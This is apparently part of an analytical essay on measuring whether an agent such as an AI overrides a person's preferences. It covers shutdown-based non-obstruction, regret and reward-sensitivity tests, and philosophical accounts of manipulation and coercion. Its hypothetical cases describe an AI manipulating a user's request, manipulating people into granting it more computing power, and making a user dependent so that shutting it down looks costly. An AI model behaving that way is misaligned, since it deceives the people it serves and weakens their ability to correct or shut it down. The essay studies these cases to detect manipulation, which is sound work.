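A list of changes to the person replaces pol. Each change alters what she wants and, as a result, how she behaves. An AI is non-obstructive if, after each change on the list, she can expect to do at least as well as she would if the AI shut down. The theorem covers changes that preserve vigilance, meaning that she is still vigilant in every case where she was before. An AI is non-obstructive for all such changes if and only if it is obedient and ensures vigilance.

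One half of the proof is fairly intuitive. If letting the AI continue would be worse than stopping it, a vigilant person asks it to stop, and an obedient AI does. So whatever her goals are, she can't expect to do worse than she would under shutdown. For the other half, Carey and Everitt show that if an AI ever disobeys or lets her vigilance lapse, they can construct a change in her goals that makes this one failure arbitrarily bad for her.

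An AI can do what is best for a person and still be obstructive. Carey and Everitt describe a version of the chatbot that manipulates the user's request and then does the opposite of what she asks. It still shuts down whenever it should, because it has worked out what she values. Suppose she only wants the chatbot to obey her. Her expected value is then −1 with this chatbot and 0 if it shuts down, so the chatbot obstructs her.

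These conditions are demanding, since a single lapse in vigilance removes the guarantee. Vigilance also depends on the person's true reward, and Carey and Everitt acknowledge that anyone with access to that reward could simply build an AI to maximise it, which would make instructions far less useful. Even when the conditions hold, they allow manipulation whose harm is outweighed by other benefits, as does default loss. For example, an AI might cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power, and a vigilant person would let it continue because the cure helps her more than the manipulation harms her.

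### What "off" means for an AI in daily use

Turner's basic comparison is with never switching the AI on. Carey and Everitt compare an AI with shutting it down after it has acted, when it may have made itself indispensable. Suppose a man's life was worth 0 before he got an AI system. The AI has since made him dependent on it, so his life is now worth −4 with it and would be worth −5 without it. The AI can be non-obstructive because he is better off with it than he would be after a shutdown, although he would have been better off never having it. Carey and Everitt address such cases with *caution*, a condition separate from non-obstruction, which requires that a person can expect to end up no lower than a neutral level if the AI shuts down. This AI fails that condition because −5 is below 0.

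Most dependence is less sinister. Suppose the woman in the kitchen has let an AI plan her dinners for ten years, and tonight's dinner is worth 0.3. The default loss depends on which alternative we compare that dinner with.

| Meaning of "off" | What she would get | Default loss |
|---|---|---|
| The AI stops working tonight, and she has forgotten how to cook | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| She uses a rival service tonight | 0.35 | 0.05 |
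| She never adopted the AI, and became a decent cook | 0.4 | 0.1 |

In the first row, the AI benefits her only because it has made her helpless. We should still hold the past fixed for some questions. If we want to know whether one of tonight's suggestions harmed her, we should compare it with the same AI running as usual without that suggestion. But judging whether the AI has been good for her requires a comparison with the life in which she learned to cook, which nobody can observe directly.

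For some systems, it is unclear what "off" should mean. Carey and Everitt point out that a sudden shutdown could be dangerous if the AI runs an electricity network, and useless if it has passed its work to other agents. They suggest that a shutdown should ideally end the AI's influence on the world and return control to the user responsibly. For the woman in the kitchen, that might mean a few weeks of cooking lessons before the AI leaves.

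A system that arranges a news feed can't do nothing, since the posts have to appear in some order. The observer therefore has to choose a default order, such as newest first, and every default loss they calculate for the feed depends on that choice.

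## The reward-sensitivity test: would the person choose differently if they wanted something else?

The sensitivity test avoids most of the trouble over defaults because it doesn't measure how well the person does. The observer holds the agent's action fixed, tries different reward functions in the person's planner, and checks whether her behaviour changes. Armstrong expected her behaviour to change a lot if she is merely incompetent, and not at all if an agent has overridden her reward.

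The cook who misreads her recipe fits his description of incompetence. If she had wanted fish instead of stew, she would have taken out the fish recipe and misread that. Unlike the regret test, which requires the observer to know her actual reward R, the sensitivity test requires only the planner and a list of rewards she might have had, the *candidate rewards*, each with a weight.

### Two ways to put a number on it

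Armstrong gave no formula for sensitivity. Two standard quantities from probability theory can measure it, but he did not propose using them this way.

The first is the *total variation distance* between the planner's outputs for two candidate rewards, Rᵢ and Rⱼ:

TV(i, j) = ½ × sum over choices c of |Pᵢ(c) − Pⱼ(c)|

Here Pᵢ(c) is the probability that a person with reward Rᵢ makes choice c after the agent's action. The distance is 0 if both rewards lead to the same choice probabilities, and 1 if they never lead to the same choice. The sensitivity is the average distance over all pairs of different candidates, with each pair weighted by the product of its two candidates' weights.

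The second is the *mutual information* between reward and choice:

I(R; C) = H(C) − H(C|R)

H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of entropy. H(C) is the uncertainty about what the person will choose before anyone knows her reward, and H(C|R) is the average uncertainty that remains once her reward is known. The difference between them is how much knowing her reward reduces the uncertainty about her choice.

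Suppose the woman has had the injection and can choose between the feast and more heroin. The two candidate rewards, enjoyment (which favours the feast) and pleasure (which favours the heroin), are equally likely. A noisy planner picks the favoured option 60% of the time.

| Planner | Chance of the feast if she wants enjoyment | Chance of the feast if she wants pleasure | Distance | Information |
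|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 100% | 0% | 1 | 1 bit |
| Noisy | 60% | 40% | 0.2 | 0.03 bits |
| Forced | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 bits |

For the noisy planner, the distance is half of 0.2 + 0.2, or 0.2. Its choices are evenly split overall, so H(C) is 1 bit. A 60:40 split has an entropy of about 0.97 bits, which leaves about 0.03 bits. The distance determines how accurately someone can guess which of the two rewards lies behind a single choice. The best possible accuracy is 60% for the noisy planner and 50% for the forced planner.

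The information falls much faster than the distance as behaviour gets noisier. If a person picks the favoured option three times in four, the distance is 0.5 but the information is only 0.19 bits. The distance therefore seems the better guide to degrees of sensitivity.

Neither number measures whether the variation benefits the person. A woman who always took the option her reward ranked last would score 1 and 1 bit, the same as the ideal planner. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) proposes a related measure, which scores behaviour against a given utility function (another name for a reward function) using models of agents at every level of competence. The worst possible policy for that function can score as high as the best, though the paper says one might prefer to give it a negative score. The high score suits Armstrong's purpose, because a person who reliably chooses what she wants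 least is incompetent, but not necessarily controlled by anyone else.

### When noise looks like control

The noisy planner is harder to reconcile with Armstrong's contrast. A tourist who can't read the menu might point to a line at random. No agent has done anything to him, but his sensitivity is exactly 0, the same as that of the woman with heroin in her blood. The 60% planner's sensitivity is only slightly higher, and an observer could easily mistake 0.03 bits on the information measure for zero. Armstrong's description of incompetence holds for errors that keep some regular relation to the reward, such as misreading a recipe, but heavy random error looks like an override.

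Part of the problem comes from scoring a single choice. Armstrong was writing about whole policies, and a weak tendency adds up over many choices. If the 60% planner faces the same two options a hundred times, with independent errors, the distance between its two patterns of behaviour rises from 0.2 to about 0.96. The forced planner stays at 0, but so does the tourist, however many dinners he orders. Real mistakes are also often not independent. A person who is tired or drunk at the start of the evening will probably make similar mistakes for the rest of it.

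Reporting the two terms of the information formula separately can distinguish someone whose choice is unpredictable, like the tourist, from someone whose choice is fixed, like the injected woman. If the menu has two dishes, the observer has 1 bit of uncertainty about the tourist's choice both before and after learning his reward. For the woman both terms are 0, because everyone knows what she will take. This method fails if the control is itself random. An agent could toss a coin and make her act on the result, or drug her drink so that she chose blindly, and she would then look like the tourist.

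Another remedy is to compare the person's sensitivity after the agent acts with what it would have been if the agent had not acted. The forced planner is rational when there has been no injection, so the injection lowers the woman's sensitivity from 1 to 0. The tourist's sensitivity was already 0 before the waiter came to the table. This comparison holds the agent responsible only for what it changed, but it again requires a default, which brings back the doubts about what "off" means.

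### The burning building

A person's choice can also be insensitive to what they want because everybody would make the same choice, whatever they wanted. Suppose a fire breaks out in the restaurant and the woman runs outside. She would have run whether she had come for the feast, the wine or the company, since she has to stay alive to enjoy any of them. Her sensitivity is 0 even though nobody has overridden her preferences.

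The obvious fix is to divide her sensitivity by that of an ideal planner in the same situation. For the injected woman the result is 0/1 = 0, and for the noisy planner it is 0.2/1 = 0.2. In the fire it is 0/0, which the observer should leave undefined. Proportional regret can also be 0/0, and treating it as 0 made sense there because a person whose options are all equally good can't choose badly. Here a 0 would mean that the fire had overridden her preferences, and using a 1 would mean concluding without evidence that she was free of control.

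The repair is fragile when the ideal planner's sensitivity is small. Suppose the observer has a hundred equally weighted candidate rewards, one of which belongs to a chef who would rather die in the fire than outlive his restaurant. An ideal planner behaves differently for 99 of the 4,950 pairs, so its sensitivity is 0.02. The woman still runs whatever her reward is, so her score is 0/0.02, or 0. Adding the chef's reward has changed the result from "no verdict" to the same score as in the heroin case. The observer could ignore cases where the ideal planner's sensitivity is below some threshold, but would have to choose the threshold.

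Dividing also fails to catch an agent that changes the situation so that only one option makes sense. If an AI set the restaurant on fire, the ideal planner would still run, and a mugger's threat works the same way.

The result also depends on how finely the observer describes the behaviour. "She left the building" is the same for every reward, but she might have carried out her violin if she loved music or her photograph album if she loved her family. A finer description can never lower the distance between two rewards and often raises it, which makes it easy to miss an override. The injected woman might take her heroin in the armchair if she likes comfort or by the window if she likes the view. An observer who records where she sits could find a sensitivity of 1 even though the drug still controls everything she cares about.

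### Which rewards are candidates?

The observer had to decide which goals belonged in Turner's set S, the goals for which an AI must not obstruct people. The sensitivity test has the same difficulty, and the weights add to it. With the enjoyment and pleasure rewards, the ideal planner has a distance of 1. Suppose the observer adds a third reward that differs from enjoyment only in being higher for saltier gravy. This reward is still higher for the feast than for the heroin, so two of the three pairs have a distance of 1 and the remaining pair has 0. With equal weights, the average falls to 2/3 because the observer has listed one taste twice, even though the woman is as rational as before.

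Dividing by the ideal planner's score fixes this example, since the same duplication lowers both numbers, but it doesn't help when an agent interferes with only one kind of reward. Suppose a shop sells ten coffees, and each of ten equally weighted candidates favours a different one. Because of an advertising campaign, the woman would buy the supermarket's own brand if she liked the local roaster's coffee best. Otherwise she would buy her favourite. Of the 45 pairs of candidates, 44 have a distance of 1, so her sensitivity is 0.98, even though she would never buy the local roaster's coffee if it were her favourite.

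The average can therefore be high even when the person's actual reward is completely overridden. The observer could count only the pairs that include her actual reward, but eight of those nine pairs still have a distance of 1, so the average is 0.89. The override shows up only in the pair that combines her reward with the one favouring the supermarket's brand, where the distance is 0. To pick out that pair, the observer has to know what she wants, and the test's main advantage over regret was that it didn't require this knowledge.

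### Reasons instead of rewards

The woman has only one actual reward function. Her policy specifies what she would do on any evening, but not what she would do if she wanted something else. We could observe those other cases only by assigning people new goals in an experiment. The ideal planner with the twisted reward and the forced planner with the enjoyment reward fit the same behaviour, but after the injection the first has a reward sensitivity of 1 and the second has 0.

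It isn't obvious which cases to consider when asking what would happen if the person wanted something else. Someone who had wanted pleasure all her life might have tried heroin at twenty and built up a tolerance, so that tonight's injection would hardly affect her. Armstrong's version of the test excludes such histories by keeping everything up to and including the agent's action fixed and changing only the reward.

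Philosophers of moral responsibility have studied a similar test. Fischer and Ravizza (1992) argue in *The Inevitable* that people are responsible for what they do when it comes from a mechanism that responds to reasons. A mechanism is the kind of process that leads to the action, such as ordinary deliberation or stimulation by an electrode in the brain. It is *weakly reasons-responsive* if, in at least one possible scenario with the same laws of nature, that kind of mechanism operates, the person has a reason to do otherwise, and she does otherwise for that reason. It is *strongly reasons-responsive* if, whenever the mechanism operated and there was sufficient reason to do otherwise, she would recognise that reason and act on it.

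The ideal planner is strongly responsive. The 60% planner isn't, but it easily passes the weak condition. This result is closer to Armstrong's view of incompetence than either numerical score is.

A person's reasons can change without any change in what she wants. *A Problem for Guidance Control* (Todd and Tognazzini, 2008) gives the example of someone who pays $50 for a concert ticket but would have refused to pay $5 million. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives a related definition, in which an agent is, roughly, something that would behave differently if its actions had different effects. Such tests have a practical advantage, because an observer who knows the person's policy π already knows how she would respond to every price.

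The drawback is that a compulsion can look like a strong preference. If the injected woman turns down an offer of $1,000 to eat the feast, the drug may be compelling her to refuse, or she may value heroin over the feast by more than $1,000. Raising the offer rules out weaker preferences, but an even stronger one could always explain her refusal.

The philosopher Alfred Mele raised a similar difficulty with the case of Fred, whose agoraphobia has kept him indoors for ten years. Fred misses his daughter's wedding, but he would have left the house if it had been on fire, since he fears fire even more than going out. One such scenario is enough for weak responsiveness. In *Replies*, Fischer and Ravizza (2000) accept that Fred is therefore responsible for staying at home, because they hold that a mechanism able to react to one reason for doing otherwise can react to any. They wouldn't blame him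 for it, and they distinguish him from a person with truly irresistible urges or one whose brain somebody is manipulating.

That distinction is useful, but it makes the candidate rewards harder to choose. If the candidates include only ordinary desires to go to weddings and concerts, Fred never leaves the house and scores 0, like the injected woman. If one of a hundred equally weighted candidates is a desire strong enough to get him to leave, he scores 0.02. A strong enough desire would also overcome the effect of most drugs and threats, so if any score above zero ruled out an override, almost none of them would count as overrides. It seems better to report how strong a desire must be to change the behaviour, and to compare that with the strength needed before the agent acted.

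Fischer and Ravizza later replaced weak responsiveness with a *moderate* version. In Todd and Tognazzini's account, the person must recognise reasons in an understandable pattern and act on a reason in at least one scenario. The pattern requirement rules out someone who recognises that $5 million is too much for a concert ticket but not that $6 million is. Neither the distance measure nor the information measure requires such a pattern, so erratic variation can raise both scores as much as sensible variation does.

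Todd and Tognazzini's objection to the moderate version resembles the coffee example. In their case, Tony slaps you to amuse a friend. He can see that other people's pain is a reason not to slap them, but he can't see this about yours. If his pattern of recognition is understandable enough to meet the moderate version's standard, he counts as responsible for slapping you, even though he could not have recognised the reason against it. If it isn't, he also doesn't count as responsible for slapping Jessica, even though he recognises her pain as a reason not to.

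One could reply that nobody can be blind to a single instance of a reason he otherwise understands. The two philosophers find this fairly plausible, but the problem returns if Tony is blind to pain in general and still recognises every other kind of reason. Their third suggestion is that the person must be able to recognise the actual reason against what he is doing. For the coffee buyer, this corresponds to checking the one pair of rewards that matters here, her own and the one her behaviour serves.

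### An intervener who never intervenes

Frankfurt (1969), in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, argued against the principle that a person is responsible for an action only if he could have done otherwise. In his best-known example, Black wants Jones to perform a certain action but prefers not to reveal his intentions. Black waits until Jones is about to decide. If he sees that Jones will choose something else, he will do whatever is needed to get his way, whether by a threat, a potion, hypnosis or direct interference with Jones's brain. Frankfurt suggests that Black might be able to predict the choice because Jones's face has always twitched just before he decided on one of the two actions, and never before he decided on the other.

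Jones, for his own reasons, chooses what Black wants, so Black does nothing. Frankfurt concludes that Jones is just as responsible as he would have been if Black had been absent, because Black didn't affect what happened.

Fischer (2012), in *The Irrelevance of Counterfactual Intervention*, moves the story to a voting booth. Black has secretly put a chip in Jones's brain. If Jones shows any inclination to vote for anyone but Obama, the chip will make him decide to vote for Obama and do so. Suppose Jones is equally likely to have a reward that favours Obama or one that favours Romney. Without the chip, he votes for whichever candidate his reward favours, so his sensitivity is 1. With it, he votes for Obama whatever his reward is, so his sensitivity is 0. But Jones actually wanted to vote for Obama, so the chip only monitored him.

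This measure gives Jones the same score as the injected woman. Frankfurt adds that a programmed machine, or even natural forces, could replace Black. A score of 0 therefore doesn't show that any agent is involved, let alone that one has acted.

Fischer also describes a version with a coin. If it lands heads, Black lets Jones vote for Obama, and if it lands tails, the chip makes him vote for Romney. If Black would treat a Romney supporter in the mirror-image way, supporters of either candidate would vote for each candidate half the time, so the sensitivity is again 0. Jones gets the same score as a tourist pointing blindly at a menu, even though he votes as he intended, for his own reasons, when the coin lands heads.

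One response is that Jones did have some freedom left. The chip needs a sign that he is about to choose Romney, and he could have produced that sign or not. *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* calls this the "flicker of freedom" reply. If the sign counts as part of Jones's behaviour, his behaviour differs completely between the two rewards, and his sensitivity on the distance measure rises from 0 to 1. However, it would also be 1 if the chip had gone off and changed his vote, since the sign would have come first. Counting the sign therefore makes the active chip look as harmless as the idle one.

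### Holding the mechanism fixed

Fischer and Ravizza's theory gives a better answer. In the version in *The Inevitable*, Sam plans to murder the mayor, and his friend Jack has installed a device in Sam's brain in case he wavers. Sam doesn't waver, and he shoots the mayor. Under the theory, Sam's responsibility depends on whether the mechanism that actually led to the shooting, his ordinary deliberation, would have responded to a reason not to shoot. The device is a different mechanism, so what it would have done is irrelevant.

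The same restriction works for sensitivity. For each candidate reward, the observer uses only what the mechanism actually at work would have produced, rather than everything that would happen.

| Case | Jones's own choice | His vote | Sensitivity | Sensitivity with the actual mechanism held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No chip | Obama | Obama | 1 | 1 |
| Chip installed but idle | Obama | Obama | 0 | 1 |
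| Chip goes off | Romney | Obama | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, the mechanism is Jones's own deliberation, which would have led him to vote for Romney if he had preferred Romney. In the last row, it is the chip, which produces a vote for Obama under either reward. The restricted measure therefore matches the verdict most people would give.

The unrestricted 0 in the middle row shows that Black was in a position to override Jones's preferences, while the restricted figure shows whether he did. Fischer and Ravizza's *Precis of Responsibility and Control* (2000) distinguishes *regulative control*, which requires real alternatives, from *guidance control*, which doesn't. The idle chip leaves Jones in charge of how he reaches his vote (guidance control) but removes his power to make the vote come out differently (regulative control). He could reasonably object to the chip when he finds out about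 it.

An obstacle that a person never encounters can also affect what they are responsible for. Fischer discusses a man who can't be bothered to save a drowning child, and who doesn't know that sharks would have eaten him before he reached the child. The sharks play no part in his decision, but because of them he doesn't seem responsible for failing to save the child. Fischer replies that the sharks change what the man is responsible for, but that he is still responsible for something.

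A more general objection applies to judging a choice by what would have happened in other cases. If Black's chip is irrelevant because it played no part in what Jones did, then Jones's behaviour under rewards he doesn't have may be irrelevant too. *Reasons Responsiveness and the Challenge of Irrelevance* attributes this challenge to the philosopher Carolina Sartorio. Fischer's account allows a reply, because it lets the actual course of events have dispositional features. A glass's brittleness is a fact about the glass even if nobody ever drops it. In the same way, the responsiveness of Jones's deliberation can be a fact about the process that produced his vote, while the chip is separate from that process.

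This answer requires a way to tell one mechanism from another. Fischer and Ravizza admit they have no explicit criterion and rely on clear cases such as Sam's. They suggest that if we are unsure about responsibility in the same cases where we are unsure about mechanisms, the theory's vagueness matches that of its subject.

The score in the heroin example depends on how the observer describes the mechanism behind the woman's choice after the injection. If the mechanism is "a brain under the influence of heroin", the forced planner gives a sensitivity of 0. If it is "choosing between two things on a table", the same mechanism was operating before the injection. The observer could then argue that she would have chosen the feast if she had wanted it and the mechanism had been working normally, which would give a score of 1. The first description seems more natural, because the drug produces the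 choice. A persuasive advertisement is harder to classify because it works through the buyer's ordinary deliberation, and reasonable observers could disagree about whether it has replaced that deliberation or only given her something else to think about.

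## Reading the two results together, and the cases both tests miss

The regret test and the sensitivity test can disagree about the same dinner, so an observer needs to know what each combination of results means. In the table below, the woman truly wants the feast (her reward is 1/2 for the feast and 0 for the heroin), and the other candidate reward is again pleasure.

| What happens | Chance she gets the feast | Chance she would get it if she wanted pleasure | Situation regret | Sensitivity |
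|---|---|---|---|---|
| She chooses competently | 100% | 0% | 0 | 1 |
| She chooses noisily | 60% | 40% | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| An agent forces her to take the heroin | 0% | 0% | 0.5 | 0 |
| An agent forces her to take the feast | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| An agent swaps the labels on the two | 0% | 100% | 0.5 | 1 |

Both results follow from the two percentages. If a is the chance that she gets the feast and b is the chance that she would get it if she wanted pleasure, then

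situation regret = (1 − a)/2

sensitivity = |a − b|

The competent woman gets what she wants, and would still do so if she wanted something else. The noisy woman gets the feast six times in ten, so she can expect 0.3 and falls short by 0.2. Only her results from before the agent acted could show whether she has always been careless or somebody sedated her. The third row is the heroin injection, which both tests catch. In the last two rows, only one of the tests detects a problem.

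### Control that does her good

Suppose the agent secretly gives her a drug that makes her eat the feast regardless of what she wants. Her regret is 0, the same as if she had chosen the feast herself, so only her reward sensitivity of 0 reveals the drug.

The reward-sensitivity test also detects the takeover of the imperfect cook, which Definition 11 misses. After the takeover she would behave the same way whatever she wanted, so her sensitivity is 0. If the agent had taught her to cook instead, she would have no regret and a sensitivity of 1. Unlike the regret test, the sensitivity test can therefore distinguish a cooking lesson from a takeover.

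In *On Liberty*, John Stuart Mill argues that a man's own good can justify reasoning or pleading with him, but not compelling him (the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses the book in its entry on coercion). Mill would therefore condemn a takeover even if it gave people what they want, as in the fourth row of the table, as well as the case in the third row.

Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, raise a similar concern about AI systems that do what people intend. They argue that a system that helps someone choose what to do can gradually narrow the options she considers, even if it is truthful and never coerces her. They want AI systems to assess people's agency separately from their reward, and to treat a loss of agency as a harm. Their evidence comes from simulations in which simple learning agents recommend actions, and chance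 biases in the recommendations can grow over time. The simulations don't show how much agency real people would lose. But the table gives an independent reason to measure the two separately, since no amount of information about regret could distinguish the first row from the fourth.

### Lies that leave her responsive

In the last row, the agent has put the heroin in the box marked "feast" and the feast in the box marked "heroin". The woman opens the box marked "feast" and takes what is inside. If she had wanted pleasure, she would have opened the other box. Her choices follow her wants exactly, so her sensitivity is as high as the competent woman's, although she always gets what she doesn't want.

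One repair is to keep the sign of a − b, so that the competent woman scores 1 and the deceived woman −1. But this only works for some lies. If the agent had told her that the feast was poisoned, she would have taken the heroin whichever reward she had. Her regret would be 0.5 and her sensitivity 0, the same as after the injection. Different lies can therefore appear in different places in the table, and an observer can't tell from the two numbers that a lie is involved. An honest mistake at the factory that printed the labels would give the same results as the swap.

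As with the lie about the larder, her regret falls to 0 if the ideal planner has only the information she was given. The agent that swapped the labels would then get a perfect score on both tests, so an observer who limits the ideal planner's information needs another way to detect lies.

### The robber and the drug company

Suppose a robber threatens to kill the woman unless she hands over her wallet. She values her life at 1 and the wallet at 0.4, so she keeps 1 if she hands it over and 0 if she refuses. She hands it over, which is her best available choice, so her situation regret is 0.

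Her choice can also depend on what she values. A courier who would rather die than give up the list of names in the wallet would refuse to hand it over. If the courier's reward is the other candidate, the sensitivity is 1, and the robber passes both tests. If all the candidates put life first, everybody would hand over the wallet, and dividing by the ideal planner's sensitivity gives no result, as in the fire. Only the action regret shows the harm. It is 0.4, because she would have had 1.4 if the robber had walked past. The robber has removed an option, as the AI did when it locked the larder.

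The sensitivity test would miss most coercion for the same reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out Robert Nozick's influential 1969 definition of coercion as six conditions. Roughly, the coercer wants to stop someone from doing something, and credibly tells her that he will make doing it worse for her than not doing it. She then refrains, partly to avoid that consequence. On this definition, coercion works only on people who respond to reasons. Nozick leaves out direct physical force, though some later writers include it. A guard who carries the woman out of the restaurant would reduce her sensitivity to 0, since she would end up on the pavement whatever she wanted.

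A threat is also hard to tell from an offer. "Your money or your life" could come from a robber or from a company selling a drug the woman needs to survive. Suppose the drug costs exactly what is in her wallet, the company could afford to give it to her, and the robber's only alternative is to leave her alone.

| Who makes the proposal | Without it, she has | If she pays | If she refuses | Situation regret | Action regret | Default loss |
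|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robber | 1.4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Drug company | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | −1 |

She faces the same choice in both cases, so no test that looks only at what she does after the proposal can tell them apart. Action regret can't either, because the company could have left her with 1.4 by giving her the drug. Default loss can, because the robber makes her worse off than she would have been otherwise, while the company saves her life.

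This again depends on the baseline. *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* mentions three reasons for using a baseline in which the victim still has her money. She may expect to keep it, want to keep it or have a right to it. Suppose the robber has taken her wallet every Friday for a year. She no longer expects to keep it, so this Friday's robbery has a default loss of 0 if the baseline is what she expects, but still 0.4 if it is what she has a right to. The loss of 0.4 seems correct, but the observer has to know what belongs to whom to calculate it, and that is not part of the victim's reward or planner.

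The same paper traces the need for a baseline to theories that define coercion by its effect on the victim. Armstrong's two tests also examine only the victim. An observer who looked at the robber instead would notice the gun, and could object to it without calculating what the woman had lost.

### Tied to the mast

Sometimes a person wants to be unable to act on what she wants. In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore him if he begs for release. While the song lasts, he stays on the ship whatever he wants, so his sensitivity is 0. If his reward is to hear the song and get home alive, his regret is also 0. (If it is what he wants while the Sirens are singing, his regret is high, but which of the two wants should count is a question about how people's preferences change.)

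These are the same results as for the woman whom the agent drugged into eating the feast, although Ulysses chose to be tied up and she did not choose to be drugged. The observer can detect this difference by measuring sensitivity from an earlier time. Measured from before he gave the order, Ulysses's sensitivity is 1, because if he had wanted to die listening to the Sirens, he would not have given it, and the ship would have sailed without him. Hers is still 0, because nothing she did that evening would have affected whether the agent drugged her. The surgeon's patient, who signed a consent form before the anaesthetic, is in the same position as Ulysses.

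Starting the measurement earlier doesn't settle every case. A woman might freely join a religious order whose superior decides where she lives and what she does for the rest of her life. *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that some philosophers consider people under such constraints not autonomous, however voluntary their original choice was. The entry objects that this view would reserve autonomy for ways of life that a particular theory approves of. For the nun, it seems best to report both the sensitivity of 1 measured from before her vows and the low sensitivity measured today. The low figure matters less for Ulysses because his ropes come off after the song.

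Other people may also stop someone from changing her mind without her asking them to. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), another Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, describes Tonya, who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back. Her friend Irving manipulates her into keeping to her decision. She has no regret if her reward is the one behind that decision. The entry suggests that Irving's action isn't wrong on balance but is still wrong to some extent, because it would have been better to help her without manipulation. That objection would be much weaker if Tonya had asked him beforehand to do whatever it took.

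### What makes an override illegitimate

Consent probably matters because of "mental integrity" and "self-determination", the two notions that Armstrong and Mindermann left out of their model. Philosophers have tried to explain both, partly by asking what manipulation is. *The Ethics of Manipulation* sorts most of their accounts of manipulation into three groups.

One group holds that manipulation bypasses or undermines reason. The political theorist Alan Ware, and later Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, describe it as hidden influence, which the target doesn't notice or doesn't understand. Joseph Raz writes that it "perverts the way that person reaches decisions" without changing her options. Massimo Renzo denies that it bypasses reason. He thinks the manipulator uses the target's own reasoning to make her fall short of doing what she has reason to do. The hidden-influence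 version has trouble explaining nagging and guilt trips, which the target almost always notices.

A second group treats manipulation as trickery. Robert Goodin tests whether the interference is deceptive and whether it goes against what we can presume the person wants. Robert Noggle extends the idea from false beliefs to other mental states that fall short of an ideal, such as guilt out of proportion to the offence. Claudia Mills describes a manipulator as offering bad reasons disguised as good ones. Anne Barnhill adds that the result is typically not in the target's interest, which brings her account closest to the regret test. *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls trickery the most influential account but rejects it. Nagging is a problem for this group too, because it needn't deceive anybody.

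Nagging fits better with the idea that manipulation is a kind of pressure. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King give the example of a doctor who makes clear that he will be upset if his patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced he needs it, but takes it to stay on good terms with the doctor. Joel Feinberg puts manipulation on a scale of force that runs from outright compulsion to simple requests. Most of these writers claim only that some manipulation works by pressure.

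Theories of autonomy start from the person's own will instead. Harry Frankfurt, who invented the case of Jones and Black, holds that people act autonomously when they wholeheartedly want to be moved by the desire that moves them. An addict who hates her craving fails this condition. But a drug could make her both crave heroin and be glad of the craving, and she would then satisfy it. If we also require her to endorse the gladness, a drug could produce that endorsement too, and so on for every further endorsement we require. John Christman and Alfred Mele avoid this problem by considering the history of a person's desires, including how she came to have the craving and the gladness.

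The next table applies a version of each account to the test cases. It assumes that both drugs are given secretly and work by producing a desire, that Frankfurt's theory is about the desire and not the drug, and that the pressure account also covers coercion.

| Account | Forced heroin | Forced feast | Swapped labels | Robbery | Ulysses's ropes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence (Ware, Susser and others) | Condemns | Condemns | Condemns | Allows | Allows |
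| Trickery (Goodin) | Condemns | Allows | Condemns | Allows | Allows |
| Pressure (Faden, Feinberg) | Allows | Allows | Allows | Condemns | Allows |
| Endorsement (Frankfurt) | Condemns | Allows | Allows | Condemns | Allows |
| History (Christman, Mele) | Condemns | Condemns | Allows | Allows | Allows |

Some of these verdicts are debatable. Goodin's test allows the forced feast because the woman wants a feast, but arguably she also wants not to be drugged. The robbery fails on the endorsement account because she would rather not be motivated by fear for her life. The last two accounts allow the swapped labels because nothing is wrong with her desire for the feast or its origin. The lie affects only her beliefs, but a broader theory of autonomy could count that as a violation too.

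No single account covers all four cases that seem wrong. We could define manipulation as either trickery or pressure, as Joel Rudinow did in 1978 when he defined it as deception or playing on a person's weakness. *The Ethics of Manipulation* criticizes this approach for leaving unclear what the two have in common. That problem matters more for a theory of manipulation than for judging a case. Barnhill argues that it is often more useful to identify the feature of an influence that worries us and ask whether it is objectionable.

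For the two drugs, one promising candidate for that feature comes from Douglas's *Protecting Minds* (2026), which defends a right against mental interference. The defence rests partly on our judgements about particular cases and partly on the idea that people own themselves. The right protects people against some actions that alter their mental states through processes that are insensitive to the reasons for and against the alteration. If the woman learned that heroin is even more dangerous than she thought, she would have another reason not to want it, but the drug would produce the same craving.

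Douglas's condition resembles the sensitivity test, but it applies to the process that changes her mind, not to the choice she makes afterwards. It rules out both the forced feast and the forced heroin, because it doesn't matter whether the new desire is good for her. The clearest infringements of the right to mental integrity are brain interventions without consent, so the surgeon's anaesthetic can be acceptable if the patient consents. Douglas also includes subliminal images and loot boxes, which are randomised prizes in computer games that condition people to keep playing. The right gives "mental integrity" a fairly precise meaning, but it probably doesn't cover the swapped labels, because she forms her false belief by reading a label, which is normally a good reason to think the box contains a feast.

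Many accounts of manipulation also require the manipulator to have some intention, which makes them hard to apply to automated systems. An algorithm might try out different versions of a website and keep whichever sells the most. The resulting design could be one we would call manipulative if a person had chosen it, even though nobody meant to manipulate the customers. *The Ethics of Manipulation* mentions several responses, including one that blames designers who took too little care to prevent this. The two tests avoid the problem because neither depends on the agent's intentions.

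Even a clear case of manipulation may be justified by its benefits to other people. If Irving, an interrogator, tricks Tonya, a terrorist, into revealing where in a city she has hidden a bomb, she will have high regret by her own reward. Most of us would still want Irving to do it. Both tests cover only the person whose choices are in question, so they can't account for the people in the city.

### An order of checks

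It makes sense to check a particular case for threats and lies before calculating either score, because those are what the scores are most likely to miss.

1. Compare the person's options before and after the agent acted, and say which baseline you are using. If the agent has removed an option or attached a penalty to one, her choice may be perfectly sensible and she may still be the victim of a theft or a threat.
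2. Compare what she believed about her options with the truth, and find out whether the agent caused any mistake. Do this before limiting what the ideal planner knows, since an ideal planner that believes the lie will hide it.
3. Ask whether the process that produced her choice would have produced a different one if she had wanted something else. Compare the answer with how she would have chosen without the agent, and with how an ideal planner would choose. A large fall in sensitivity suggests control, even if she is better off.
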